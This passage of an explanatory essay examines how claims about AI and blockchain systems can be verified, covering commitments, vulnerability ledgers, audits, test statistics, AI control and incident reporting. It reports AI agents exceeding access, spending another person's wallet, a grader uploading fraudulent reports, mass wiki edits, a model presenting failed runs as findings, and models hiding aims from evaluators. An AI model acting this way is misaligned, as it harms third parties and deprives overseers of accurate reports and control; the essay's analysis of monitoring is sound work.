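A commitment can mislead even after its author opens it. Suppose a forecaster wants to appear able to predict whether bitcoin will rise or fall on each of the next ten days. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences. He commits to each one separately, waits ten days and opens only the correct one. The hash proves that he wrote down a perfect forecast in advance, but it doesn't reveal the 1,023 wrong ones. This is the same selection problem as the best-of-27 problem from Chatbot Arena. To prevent it, the author has to publish a full list of commitments and account for every entry.

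### The Mythos commitments and how many Anthropic opened

The April article contained 15 commitments. Anthropic promised to open each one no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to whoever maintained the software. On July 17, 101 days after publication, Anthropic still listed all 15 as hashes. That didn't necessarily break the promise, since Anthropic may have reported some flaws late. But one commitment concerned a flaw that became public the day the article appeared, so secrecy was no longer a strong reason to keep that report closed.

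In May, Anthropic started a much larger public ledger for flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers when the ledger launched, according to the accompanying dashboard (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, the ledger held 7,349 commitments. It uses a longer hash and a different file format from the commitments in the April article, so opening a ledger entry doesn't open an April commitment, even if both concern the same flaw.

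The nearest published figure for opened commitments is the number of entries the ledger lists as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217, or about 3 percent. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some incentive to belittle a rival source, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the same number.

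The ledger's rules deal with the forecaster's trick fairly well. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that hashes are never removed and that withdrawn and duplicate entries stay visible. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,650 duplicates, which a company hiding its failures would have preferred to delete. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers see only the hash and the date and can't tell what was wrong with the entry. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Most of the 37,966 candidates its models had produced by November have no commitment.

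The dates are weaker evidence. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and, as Anthropic (2026) discloses, can be earlier than the day the hash was computed. Updates also arrive in large batches, and Garrity (2026) says in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that this makes the ledger's timestamps misleading. A careful reader should trust only the date a hash first appeared in public. Anthropic could use Bitcoin to prevent backdating by combining each day's hashes into one and putting it in a transaction.

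Anthropic was slow to open entries at first. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity) reports that in June, ten entries had passed the company's 90-day limit without being opened. The one flaw Anthropic had named by catalog number in April was missing from the ledger, though it was on the dashboard by November. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that from 2027 the limit falls to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, partly because other people's AI may find the same flaws in the meantime. If Anthropic keeps to the new limits, outsiders will be able to check its claims much sooner.

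### Who confirmed the flaws

Most of the evidence for the April claim has come from people who examined the flaws, and little from the hashes. By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 percent, as real. Maintainers had fixed 629. So Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models did find thousands of real vulnerabilities. A commenter on *Against Credulous AI Hype* argued in the spring that lying about this would be a strange marketing ploy because Anthropic would soon get caught, and that argument has held up.

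The 94.2 percent shouldn't be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. The firms work for Anthropic, and their count of real flaws includes some that others had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The severity of the flaws is less clear. Anthropic's dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 flaws. Claude rated 77 percent of them "critical" or "high", the top two categories, and the firms rated 76 percent that way. But the firms agreed on only 170 of the 302 that Claude called critical. In September, Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may also be reluctant to call their own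 mistakes critical.

The results were less favorable for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five supposed vulnerabilities from Mythos and confirmed one. Anthropic later offered open-source projects a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them. Of curl's 34 published reports from that service, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. Curl may be unusually well tested, which would make new reports about it more likely to be wrong. Even so, the figures show that a count of "findings" depends heavily on who has checked them.

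### The cryptography statement of December 5

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the public even less to check in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses that their unreleased models had found in internet cryptography. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they name no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Three US agencies have confirmed parts of this. On December 2, they said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In a separate notice that day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters couldn't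 immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, since a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them in a few years, which worries an intelligence agency more than it worries an online shopper.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This is the best outside evidence, because the agency has its own cryptographers and no stake in either company. But it hasn't published its reasoning. Bloomingbit (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

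The secrecy seems justified because the December findings concern systems that people use now. Anthropic did publish the better attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed signature method, but hardly anyone depended on HAWK yet. The companies could still have included a cryptographic commitment to the December findings in their statement, which would have helped to settle later who knew what by December 5 without revealing them. The hash program that Anthropic uses for its ledger is probably safe for this purpose, because the companies say that the US government's new post-quantum standards are unaffected, and those standards rely on the same family of hashes.

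Bitcoin's easy check works only if nobody can forge Ana's signature. The signatures depend on elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief points out that the statement includes nothing about whether the weaknesses affect that mathematics.

### Proving a result without revealing it

A person can sometimes show that she can do something without revealing how. Suppose Ana claims to have a fast way to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given number. Ben picks two primes in secret and sends her their product, 3,233. She replies with 53 and 61, and he multiplies them to check. With numbers hundreds of digits long, this would be very convincing, and Ben would learn nothing about her method.

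OpenAI and Anthropic may not be able to offer such a demonstration. A weakness can make a code a million times easier to break and still leave it too hard for any computer, so the companies would have no broken code to show. A challenge would also reveal which algorithm is affected.

A zero-knowledge proof is a more general way to show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, Ben is color-blind and has two marbles that look identical to him. Ana says one is red and one is green. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the marbles were the same color, Ana could only guess, and she would be right half the time. Her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million (1/2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colors differ, but he still doesn't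 know which marble is red.

Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, showed how a person can prove that she knows a flaw in a program without revealing the flaw. A developer could use the same idea for a benchmark score. It would publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, then prove that this exact model gave the reported answers to the benchmark questions, without revealing the numbers that make up the model.

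The obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. At that rate, proving a benchmark of 1,000 questions would take about 250 hours on one machine. Frontier models are much larger and can write very long answers, so proving their results would take far longer. The proof is small, at under 200 kilobytes, and as with mining a block, the person making the claim does almost all the computation. These figures are two years old, and Anthropic's security researchers published a progress report on "provable inference" for language models in November 2026, so at least one developer is working on the problem.

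### Secure hardware

Another method takes less computation but requires special processors. These can run a program in a sealed area designed to prevent even the computer's owner from reading or altering its contents. The processor then uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it ran.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose using this for AI testing. The developer loads its model into the sealed area, the auditor loads the test, and neither can see what the other has loaded. The program runs the test, and the chip signs a report that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype and tested it with Llama 3.1, which anyone can download.

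This would solve two problems that came up with o3. The model could answer Epoch's questions without OpenAI reading them. A customer could also compare the hash in the report with the hash of the model that answers her requests, if the developer also ran its ordinary service on such chips. That would be AI's closest equivalent to Etherscan's check that the published code matches the code in use.

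Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured the slowdown at under 7 percent for most typical requests on a common AI chip. At that rate, a test that normally costs $10,000 to run might cost about $700 more. Engineers would also need time to set up the confidential computing, which could be the larger expense for a frontier model spread over many chips.

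A signed report takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it requires more trust. The proof depends on mathematics, while the report depends on the chip's manufacturer and on nobody having tampered with the chip. In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that a person with physical access to a server could forge such reports using less than $1,000 of equipment. An AI developer being audited has physical access to its own servers, so for an important test the auditor would want the machine in a building that the developer doesn't control.

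### A proved score on a bad test

Even if the chip is sound and the signed report gives a model's score as 72 percent, that score can mislead if the test was bad. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, using a copy of part of the browser without some of its defenses. The model fully succeeded 72 percent of the time, but *Against Credulous AI Hype* points out that it nearly always used the same two flaws, which Firefox's makers had since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4 percent.

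Both figures are correct, and a zero-knowledge proof could have certified either. The 72 percent shows that the model could exploit two particular flaws very reliably, far beyond what the previous model could do. The 4.4 percent is more relevant to how it would do against a fully updated browser, though even that figure comes from a browser with some defenses missing.

A test can also be faulty, which is worse than being narrow. *Against Credulous AI Hype* also cites an analysis in which a program scored 100 percent on several major benchmarks by exploiting scoring errors, without solving a single task. A secure chip would still have signed that result, as well as any score on the FrontierMath problems that Epoch later had to correct.

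A signed report also covers only the run that the developer chose to show. To keep the developer from showing only its best run, the auditor can have the chip assign each run a number in order and reject any report unless she also gets all the earlier ones.

Anyone can easily check a Bitcoin transaction without trusting its sender, and almost the same kind of check works for mathematical proofs written in Lean. It works for benchmark scores with some changes, because someone still has to judge the test. It doesn't work for a claim such as "this model won't help anyone build a weapon", because nobody has written the exact definition of "help" that Lean would need to check a proof of it.

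## Security audits of smart contracts and safety claims about AI

Nobody can prove that a model will never help with a weapon, so the evidence has to come from people who look for failures and don't find any. Smart-contract developers have relied on this kind of evidence for years. They pay specialists to look for flaws in their code before customers put money in, and thieves look for flaws in the same code afterward.

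One success shows that something works, but a claim that it will not fail covers every input anyone might try, including those nobody has thought of. A reviewer can refute that claim by finding a serious flaw, but if the reviewer finds none, the report looks the same whether the code is sound or the reviewer missed something.

### The robbery of Euler Finance

Euler Finance was a lending program on the Ethereum blockchain. Borrowers put up tokens as collateral. If a borrower's collateral fell too low, anyone could pay off the debt and take the collateral at a discount.

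The company behind it, Euler Labs, writes that it paid for far more security reviews than usual. rekt.news' *Euler Finance* counts six auditing firms. Euler Labs also bought $10 million of insurance and offered a $1 million bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

In 2022 an outsider used the bug bounty to report a small flaw that every reviewer had missed. Euler Labs wrote a fix, which included a new function that let users donate their deposits to the program's reserves. It sent the fix to Sherlock, a firm that reviewed and insured the program. Sherlock didn't spot a problem, and the fix went live that July.

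The new function didn't check that users could still cover their loans after donating. On March 13, 2023, a thief donated enough collateral to make an account insolvent on purpose, then used another account to collect the discount for liquidating it, which was worth more than the donation. The thief took roughly $197 million within about 20 minutes, and returned the money over the following weeks, by which time it was worth about $240 million because the price of ether had risen.

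Omniscia, one of the six firms, said that the flawed feature had been outside the scope of all its audits, according to CryptoPotato. That is a fair defense, but it doesn't help a depositor who had heard that six firms had checked the program. Sherlock accepted responsibility and agreed to pay a $4.5 million claim, about 2 percent of the loss. As an insurer, it had the financial motive that supporters of compulsory AI insurance are counting on, but it still missed the flaw. Euler Labs said nobody had considered that users might make themselves insolvent by donating, because no ordinary user would want to.

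### Whether thieves rob reviewed contracts less often

The crypto industry calls its security reviews of smart contracts "audits", but by accountants' standards they are limited-scope reports that cover only named pieces of code at a specific date.

*SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) compared audited and unaudited projects on two blockchains. By the end of April 2022, thieves had attacked 23 of 563 audited projects (4.1 percent) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5 percent). That gap is too large to be due to chance, but the audits may not explain all of it, because teams that pay for an audit are probably more careful in other ways.

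Zhou and colleagues collected their lists of audits in June 2022, after the attacks, which skews the comparison in two ways. Audits look better than they are because a project that shut down after an attack never had the chance to get one. But a project first audited after an attack still counted as audited, which makes audits look worse. The researchers call their result a rough approximation.

A separate analysis found no strong evidence that preventive measures such as audits reduce harm. This doesn't contradict the first result, because the analysis included only projects that thieves had already attacked. It tested whether the measures make a robbery less damaging, not whether they prevent one.

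Later figures also suggest that thieves hit audited projects less often than unaudited ones. Beyer (2026), in *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, examined 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, with total losses of $7.76 billion. Of these, 105, or 48 percent, hit projects that had at least one public audit. In the sample that Zhou and colleagues used, 73 percent of projects had audits. If that share also held for projects in general during Beyer's period, thieves hit audited projects only about a third as often as unaudited ones. The estimate is crude because the two studies cover different years and different kinds of business.

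Many of the thefts from audited projects had nothing to do with the code the auditors read. In Beyer's data, stolen keys, tricked staff and other failures outside the code caused about half of all losses. In the largest theft, in February 2025, thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking staff into approving a harmful change to a contract. Auditors had reviewed the contract, but not the system staff used to approve changes.

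Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) examined 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 in *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* and found earlier audits for 68 of them. In 46 of the 68, the attack exploited something outside the scope of every audit. In 20, it exploited something an audit had covered, and two were unclear. The 46 accounted for 94 percent of the money lost, or 72 percent without the two largest thefts. For the 20, the closest audit was typically a year and a half old.

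Beyer and two of the three researchers behind the 2026 dataset work for firms that sell security reviews, so they have a reason to blame the scope of audits rather than the skill of auditors. Still, the 20 attacks on code within an audit's scope show that skill matters too. Gattermayer and colleagues also acknowledge that their data can't show how well audits work, because it includes only projects that were attacked.

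### Formal verification and bug bounties

A computer can sometimes prove that a program has a given property for every possible input, much as Lean checks a theorem. Programmers call this formal verification. It gives more certainty than any number of tests, but only about the property somebody chose to prove.

Balancer, a program for swapping tokens, had such proofs and still lost more than $100 million on November 3, 2025. One step in its calculations rounded in the trader's favor. The error was normally trivial, but the thieves created conditions that made it significant. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that in 2022 the firm had proved that users' balances could never add up to more than the total supply of a pool's tokens, and that no new tokens could appear without new assets to back them. Neither property ruled out the theft. With hindsight, Certora named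 two that would have: swapping a token for another and back again should never leave a trader with more than at the start, and no operation should lower the value of a share in the pool.

Human reviewers had come close to finding the flaw. Trail of Bits flagged the rounding problem in a related part of Balancer in 2021, according to its *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The firm rated the problem "undetermined severity" because it couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it there. In 2022 the firm reviewed the type of pool that thieves later robbed, but the math code containing the flaw was out of scope. Another firm, OpenZeppelin, had reviewed Balancer before the flaw existed, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025).

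Automated tools that scan for known kinds of flaw also have limits. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) tested five such tools on 127 real attacks and found that they miss flaws in a project's overall design.

A bug bounty attracts people who don't share the reviewers' assumptions and pays them only if they find something. Euler's bounty turned up a flaw that all its reviewers had missed, though the fix then created a much worse one. An unclaimed bounty is harder to interpret, because there may be no flaw, few people may have looked, or someone may have found a flaw and decided to steal instead. For someone who cares only about money, a 1 percent chance of getting away with $197 million is worth more on average than a certain $1 million.

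The money in a smart contract also gives thieves a constant incentive to look for flaws. Euler's flawed function went about eight months without being exploited despite that incentive, which was some evidence that it was safe, but that evidence was misleading.

### Scoring AI models in stolen dollars

In 2025, Anthropic used flaws in smart contracts to measure what AI models can do, because the loss from such a flaw can be measured in dollars. Its benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. AI agents attack simulated copies, and their score is the value of the tokens they would have taken. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* quotes the main result: in simulation, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took $4.6 million from contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. They succeeded on 19 of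 34 such contracts, according to CyberInsider.

This makes the score partly independent of Anthropic, which chose the test but didn't set the token prices. Real thieves had also already exploited the flaws. The dollar total has a weakness, because a few thefts are far larger than the rest. In Beyer's data, eight of the 218 thefts caused half the losses. A single contract holding a lot of money could therefore determine which model scores higher, so the count of 19 out of 34 is a useful addition.

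Every contract in the benchmark was known to have a flaw, which makes the task easier than an ordinary search. In a separate experiment, agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 would have earned $3,694 at a cost of about $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Those models are now a year old, and newer ones are much better at this work.

The results are good evidence of a capability but much weaker evidence of safety. The agents found no flaws in nearly all of the 2,849 contracts, but that doesn't show those contracts are sound.

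### What a clean test record allows

The calculation for 1,000 refused requests works for any number of tests. The tester takes the chance that a system with a true failure rate *p* passes *n* tests in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, sets it to 5 percent and takes logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

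| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. The bound is not an estimate of the system's actual failure rate, which may be zero.

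The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that the tester notices every failure, and that the system stays the same after the test. Suppose a tester writes ten dangerous requests and rewords each one 100 times. If the model always treats the rewordings of a request alike, the tester has in effect run only ten tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 percent to about 26 percent. Even with 1,000 independent tests, if the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.6 percent, so a clean result could still mean as many as 60,000 failures in 10 million uses.

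Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. A test made up of typical Euler transactions would almost never have included a user who donated enough to become insolvent, so it would have put Euler's failure rate at practically zero until a thief chose that input. Even without an attacker, a test can miss what ordinary people do. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog that some unforeseen failures arise only under the full range of real use.

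The rule also counts every failure equally. Thirty thousand slightly rude answers may matter less than one answer that helps somebody build a weapon.

### Tests of behavior and hidden aims

More tests may not help to verify some claims. In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments increasingly want evidence of properties that behavioral tests can't establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives.

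Their argument holds however many tests are run. Suppose one model has no hidden aim, and another has one but suppresses it during every evaluation. Both pass, so a clean record is equally likely from either model and gives no reason to think that a developer has the first rather than the second. Real models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and concluded that none matched that access on every claim. They accept that behavioral tests are good enough for narrower claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a certain ability. They rate Singapore's testing scheme highest because it is mostly limited to such claims.

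For the rest, Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internals. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers will contain 100 deceptive ones and set off about 10,000 false alarms. Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that evidence from a model's internals may be just as fragile. If trials can't make it reliable, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

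The best reply is that people don't need to know a model's goals if they can limit what it can do. In an approach researchers call AI control, a developer restricts an agent's access, monitors its actions and stops it when something looks wrong. Auditors would then test whether these safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it.

Seth and Sankarapu answer that this is a different question from the one many laws address, which is about the model itself. By their summary, California's law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report incidents. They infer from this that the law presumes proof that a model has no hidden objectives. But they concede that such laws may deliberately require a sound process because nobody can supply proof.

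A clean behavioral record can't rule out a well-hidden aim, but a limit on harm is more useful in practice because people can test it. Such a limit depends on safeguards that work quickly enough, and smart contracts show how slow the response can be. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of 183 victims had an emergency pause. Only 51 of them used it within 48 hours and only one within the first hour, while the theft from Euler took about 20 minutes.

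### OpenAI's monitoring and its 19 incidents

OpenAI does this kind of monitoring. AiNews describes an earlier version, built on GPT-5.4, that reviewed tens of millions of sessions by internal coding agents and flagged misbehavior within 30 minutes. It reports that scheming and sabotage had not appeared in real use. Lesser problems, such as deception or getting around restrictions, each affected less than 1 percent of traffic, which could still mean nearly 100,000 of every ten million sessions.

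In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of individual incidents under a new framework, starting with six (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By October 16, its list had 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later.

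In June, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. On June 26, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet, questioned whether it had permission to use it, and decided to spend money from it to complete a task. It later reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the incident in September. On October 6, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found.

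The earlier statement about monitoring may still have been accurate, because it concerned coding agents working inside the company, while several of the incidents happened during training or testing. OpenAI later said it had extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic of this sort, which implies that some had not been monitored before. The auditors at Bybit had likewise checked something other than what failed. Whether the incidents count as "sabotage" also depends on how OpenAI defines the word. But a reader told that monitoring had found no high-severity misbehavior would probably not have expected these incidents.

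*Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for outside programmers, warns that monitoring can miss problems and recommends human approval for important actions.

The list also leaves out some of what became public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed that its agents were writing to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective made the episode public after finding about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehavior it had already shared, and that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such things. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying that it needed standards for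 sharing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". The distinction is sensible, because the owner of a website can't tell from an average rate of misbehavior whether an agent has been there.

### What would make a safety claim checkable

AI developers can also use bounties, paying outsiders to get past a model's safeguards. A successful entry is usually easy to verify by trying the same prompt again. But outsiders can't trigger failures that happen in private training runs. An unclaimed prize is useful evidence only if the developer also publishes how many people tried, how long they spent and what access they had. Somebody also has to test each fix, as Euler's history shows.

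Incident records need larger changes. A theft from a smart contract appears on a public blockchain, and within minutes of the Euler theft, outsiders had started working out what went wrong. Most AI incidents take place on the developer's computers, so the public learns about them only if the developer notices and reports them, or if an agent leaves traces elsewhere. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in its public database, classifies that breach as an incident that caused actual harm, but even an independent database can include only what has come to light.

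The number of incidents a developer publishes is also a poor measure of safety, because it rises when monitoring improves. A developer that has published 19 incidents may be safer than one that has published none. A useful record would include how many runs the developer monitored and, for each incident, when it happened, when the developer found it and when the public learned of it. The delay between the first two dates matters because a 15-day reporting deadline does little good if the developer takes three months to notice the incident. Investigators would also need the agent's activity logs and a list of the tools it could use.

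*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. These near misses are especially important for rare disasters, because without them there would be almost nothing to learn from until a disaster happened.

AI developers can adopt the practice of stating failure conditions from smart contract audits almost unchanged. Before testing or releasing a system, the developer writes down what result would show that its safety claim is false. Certora's rule about swapping a token back and forth is a good model, because it is precise and the Balancer theft violated it. An AI developer could claim that no agent in training will enter an outside system without permission, and promise to withdraw the claim if one does. A developer that says only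 "our agents are safe" has named no such result. Seth and Sankarapu state a failure condition for their own argument, which they would substantially revise if evaluators began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release without examining models' internals.

A failure condition takes little effort to write, and it prevents a developer from deciding after the fact that a bad result doesn't count. But it covers only the failures that somebody thought of, and nobody at Euler or Sherlock thought that a borrower might become insolvent on purpose. Finding the other failures requires bounties and incident records.

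## Blockchain pilots and AI at work

A system can do exactly what its maker promised and still be no better than what its users already had. A code review or a benchmark score won't show whether the system is an improvement, because that depends on what else the users could have done with their time and money.

During the crypto boom, exchanges, shipping companies and aid organizations tried blockchains on ordinary business problems, often without selling a token. Most seem to have been sincere, which makes their projects a closer match for AI products than FTX or Terra.

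### A shipping platform that worked

In January 2018, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced a platform for world trade, later called TradeLens. *TradeLens*, an IBM blog post (Scott, 2018), lists the platform's goals as cheaper shipping, better tracking and an end to the inefficiencies of paper.

Suppose an exporter in Kenya sends a container of avocados to Rotterdam. The exporter, two ports, the shipping line and customs each keep their own records and send each other documents. On TradeLens they would use the same record, and the blockchain would stop any one of them from changing it without the others knowing.

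TradeLens looked like a success by mid-2019, when, according to ABI Research, five of the six largest ocean carriers were using it. But on November 30, 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close the platform and take it offline by the end of March (release carried in PortNews' *A.P. Moller*, 2022). *IBM and Maersk discontinue blockchain trade platform* (Rogerson, 2022) quotes Maersk's Rotem Hershko as saying that they had "successfully developed a viable platform" but had not achieved "full global industry collaboration". Without that collaboration, TradeLens could not meet its financial targets.

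Hershko was probably right that the technology worked, since large carriers had used it for years. But a shared record is useful only if nearly everybody uses it. If customs in Rotterdam isn't on the platform, the exporter still has to send the papers as well as update the shared record.

Analysts quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* (2022) said that the shipping industry was slow to adopt technology and wary of a product partly owned by a competitor. A blockchain could show a rival carrier that Maersk had not altered a record, but Maersk would still own part of the business that ran the platform.

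The number of carriers that had joined was weak evidence of usefulness, since a carrier could join because its rivals had, send some data and keep using its old paperwork. The number that had stopped using the old paperwork would have been better evidence.

### The Australian exchange's old system

The Australian stock exchange, ASX, runs a system called CHESS that records who owns which shares and completes each trade by exchanging shares for money. In December 2017, according to EY, ASX decided to replace CHESS with distributed ledger technology (blockchains and similar shared records). The new system was going to be the world's first industrial-scale use of blockchain, according to Small Caps' *ASX scraps blockchain-based CHESS replacement project*.

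A shared record had some appeal, because brokers have to reconcile their own books with the exchange's. Bitcoin needs thousands of matching copies of its record because nobody is in charge of it, but ASX was in charge of this one, and every broker already relied on it. An ordinary database with a good connection for brokers could have provided much of the same benefit.

ASX and its supplier, Digital Asset, planned to launch the system in April 2021 but missed that date and later ones. In August 2022, ASX called in the consulting firm Accenture, which found problems with the system's complexity and readiness and with the management of the supplier, according to Finextra's *ASX takes A$250m hit after scrapping DLT-based Chess replacement project*. EY counts 45 recommendations in Accenture's report. On November 17, ASX (2022) announced that it would reconsider the whole project and write off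 A$245 million to A$255 million for the unfinished software, which it had been counting as an asset.

Accenture's *ASX CHESS Replacement Application Delivery Review* (2022) states that it is solely for ASX's benefit and that nobody else may rely on it. It was a limited-scope report, like the ones accountants wrote for crypto exchanges, but it was useful because ASX acted on the bad news. However, it came very late. Investment News NZ's *ASX flushes A$250m down blockchain sinkhole* reports that Joseph Longo, who chaired Australia's financial regulator, called it "altogether unsatisfactory" that such findings could emerge at that stage.

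A finished blockchain system might still have been useful. Complexity and supplier problems can cause any large software project to fail, and an ordinary replacement might also have run late. But to justify the extra risk of being first, a blockchain had to offer something that an ordinary replacement could not. Meanwhile, the old CHESS remained "secure and stable", according to the announcement reprinted in Mondo Visione's *CHESS Replacement* (2022). In 2023, ASX chose conventional software for its second attempt.

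### Forty-three projects without results

In 2018, John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who specialize in evaluating aid programs, searched the internet and found 43 blockchain projects. Many came with grand claims about what they had achieved. In a passage reproduced by ICTworks, the three write that they found no documentation or evidence of the claimed results, and no practical lessons from the projects.

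An internet search can miss internal reports, and some of the projects may have been too new to have results. Still, people running a successful project have a reason to publish its results. If ten of the 43 projects had succeeded and each had a 50 percent chance of putting its evidence online, the chance of finding nothing would be about 0.1 percent. If each had only a 20 percent chance, the chance of finding nothing would be about 11 percent. So there were probably few well-documented successes, though some projects may have succeeded without anyone writing them up.

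The question was still open in June 2023, when Frontier Technologies Hub's *Blockchain for International Development and Humanitarian Use Cases*, a review funded by UK aid, began with the evidence for the value blockchain adds.

To measure that value, an evaluator has to compare the blockchain with the best ordinary alternative. Suppose the avocado exporter's paperwork takes ten days by post, but two days on either a blockchain platform or a plain website with the same electronic forms. The pilot's team will report that blockchain saved eight days, when the electronic forms account for the whole saving.

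The evaluator also has to wait until the pilot is over. During a pilot, the supplier often sends its best engineers and charges little or nothing, and the customer's keenest staff volunteer. A buyer needs to know how well the system works a year later, at full price, when the rest of the staff are using it too.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

For much of what companies want from AI, the ordinary alternative is a person. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October 2026 test in which Epoch AI used its own staff's work as the standard. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

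Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment and allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

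Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer who relied on the index would have missed this difference. On one task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, which may be the fairer comparison for a firm that would otherwise hire one.

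The result of "none" makes AI look less capable than it is, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and now partly automates that work. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, only tasks that AI fails will remain.

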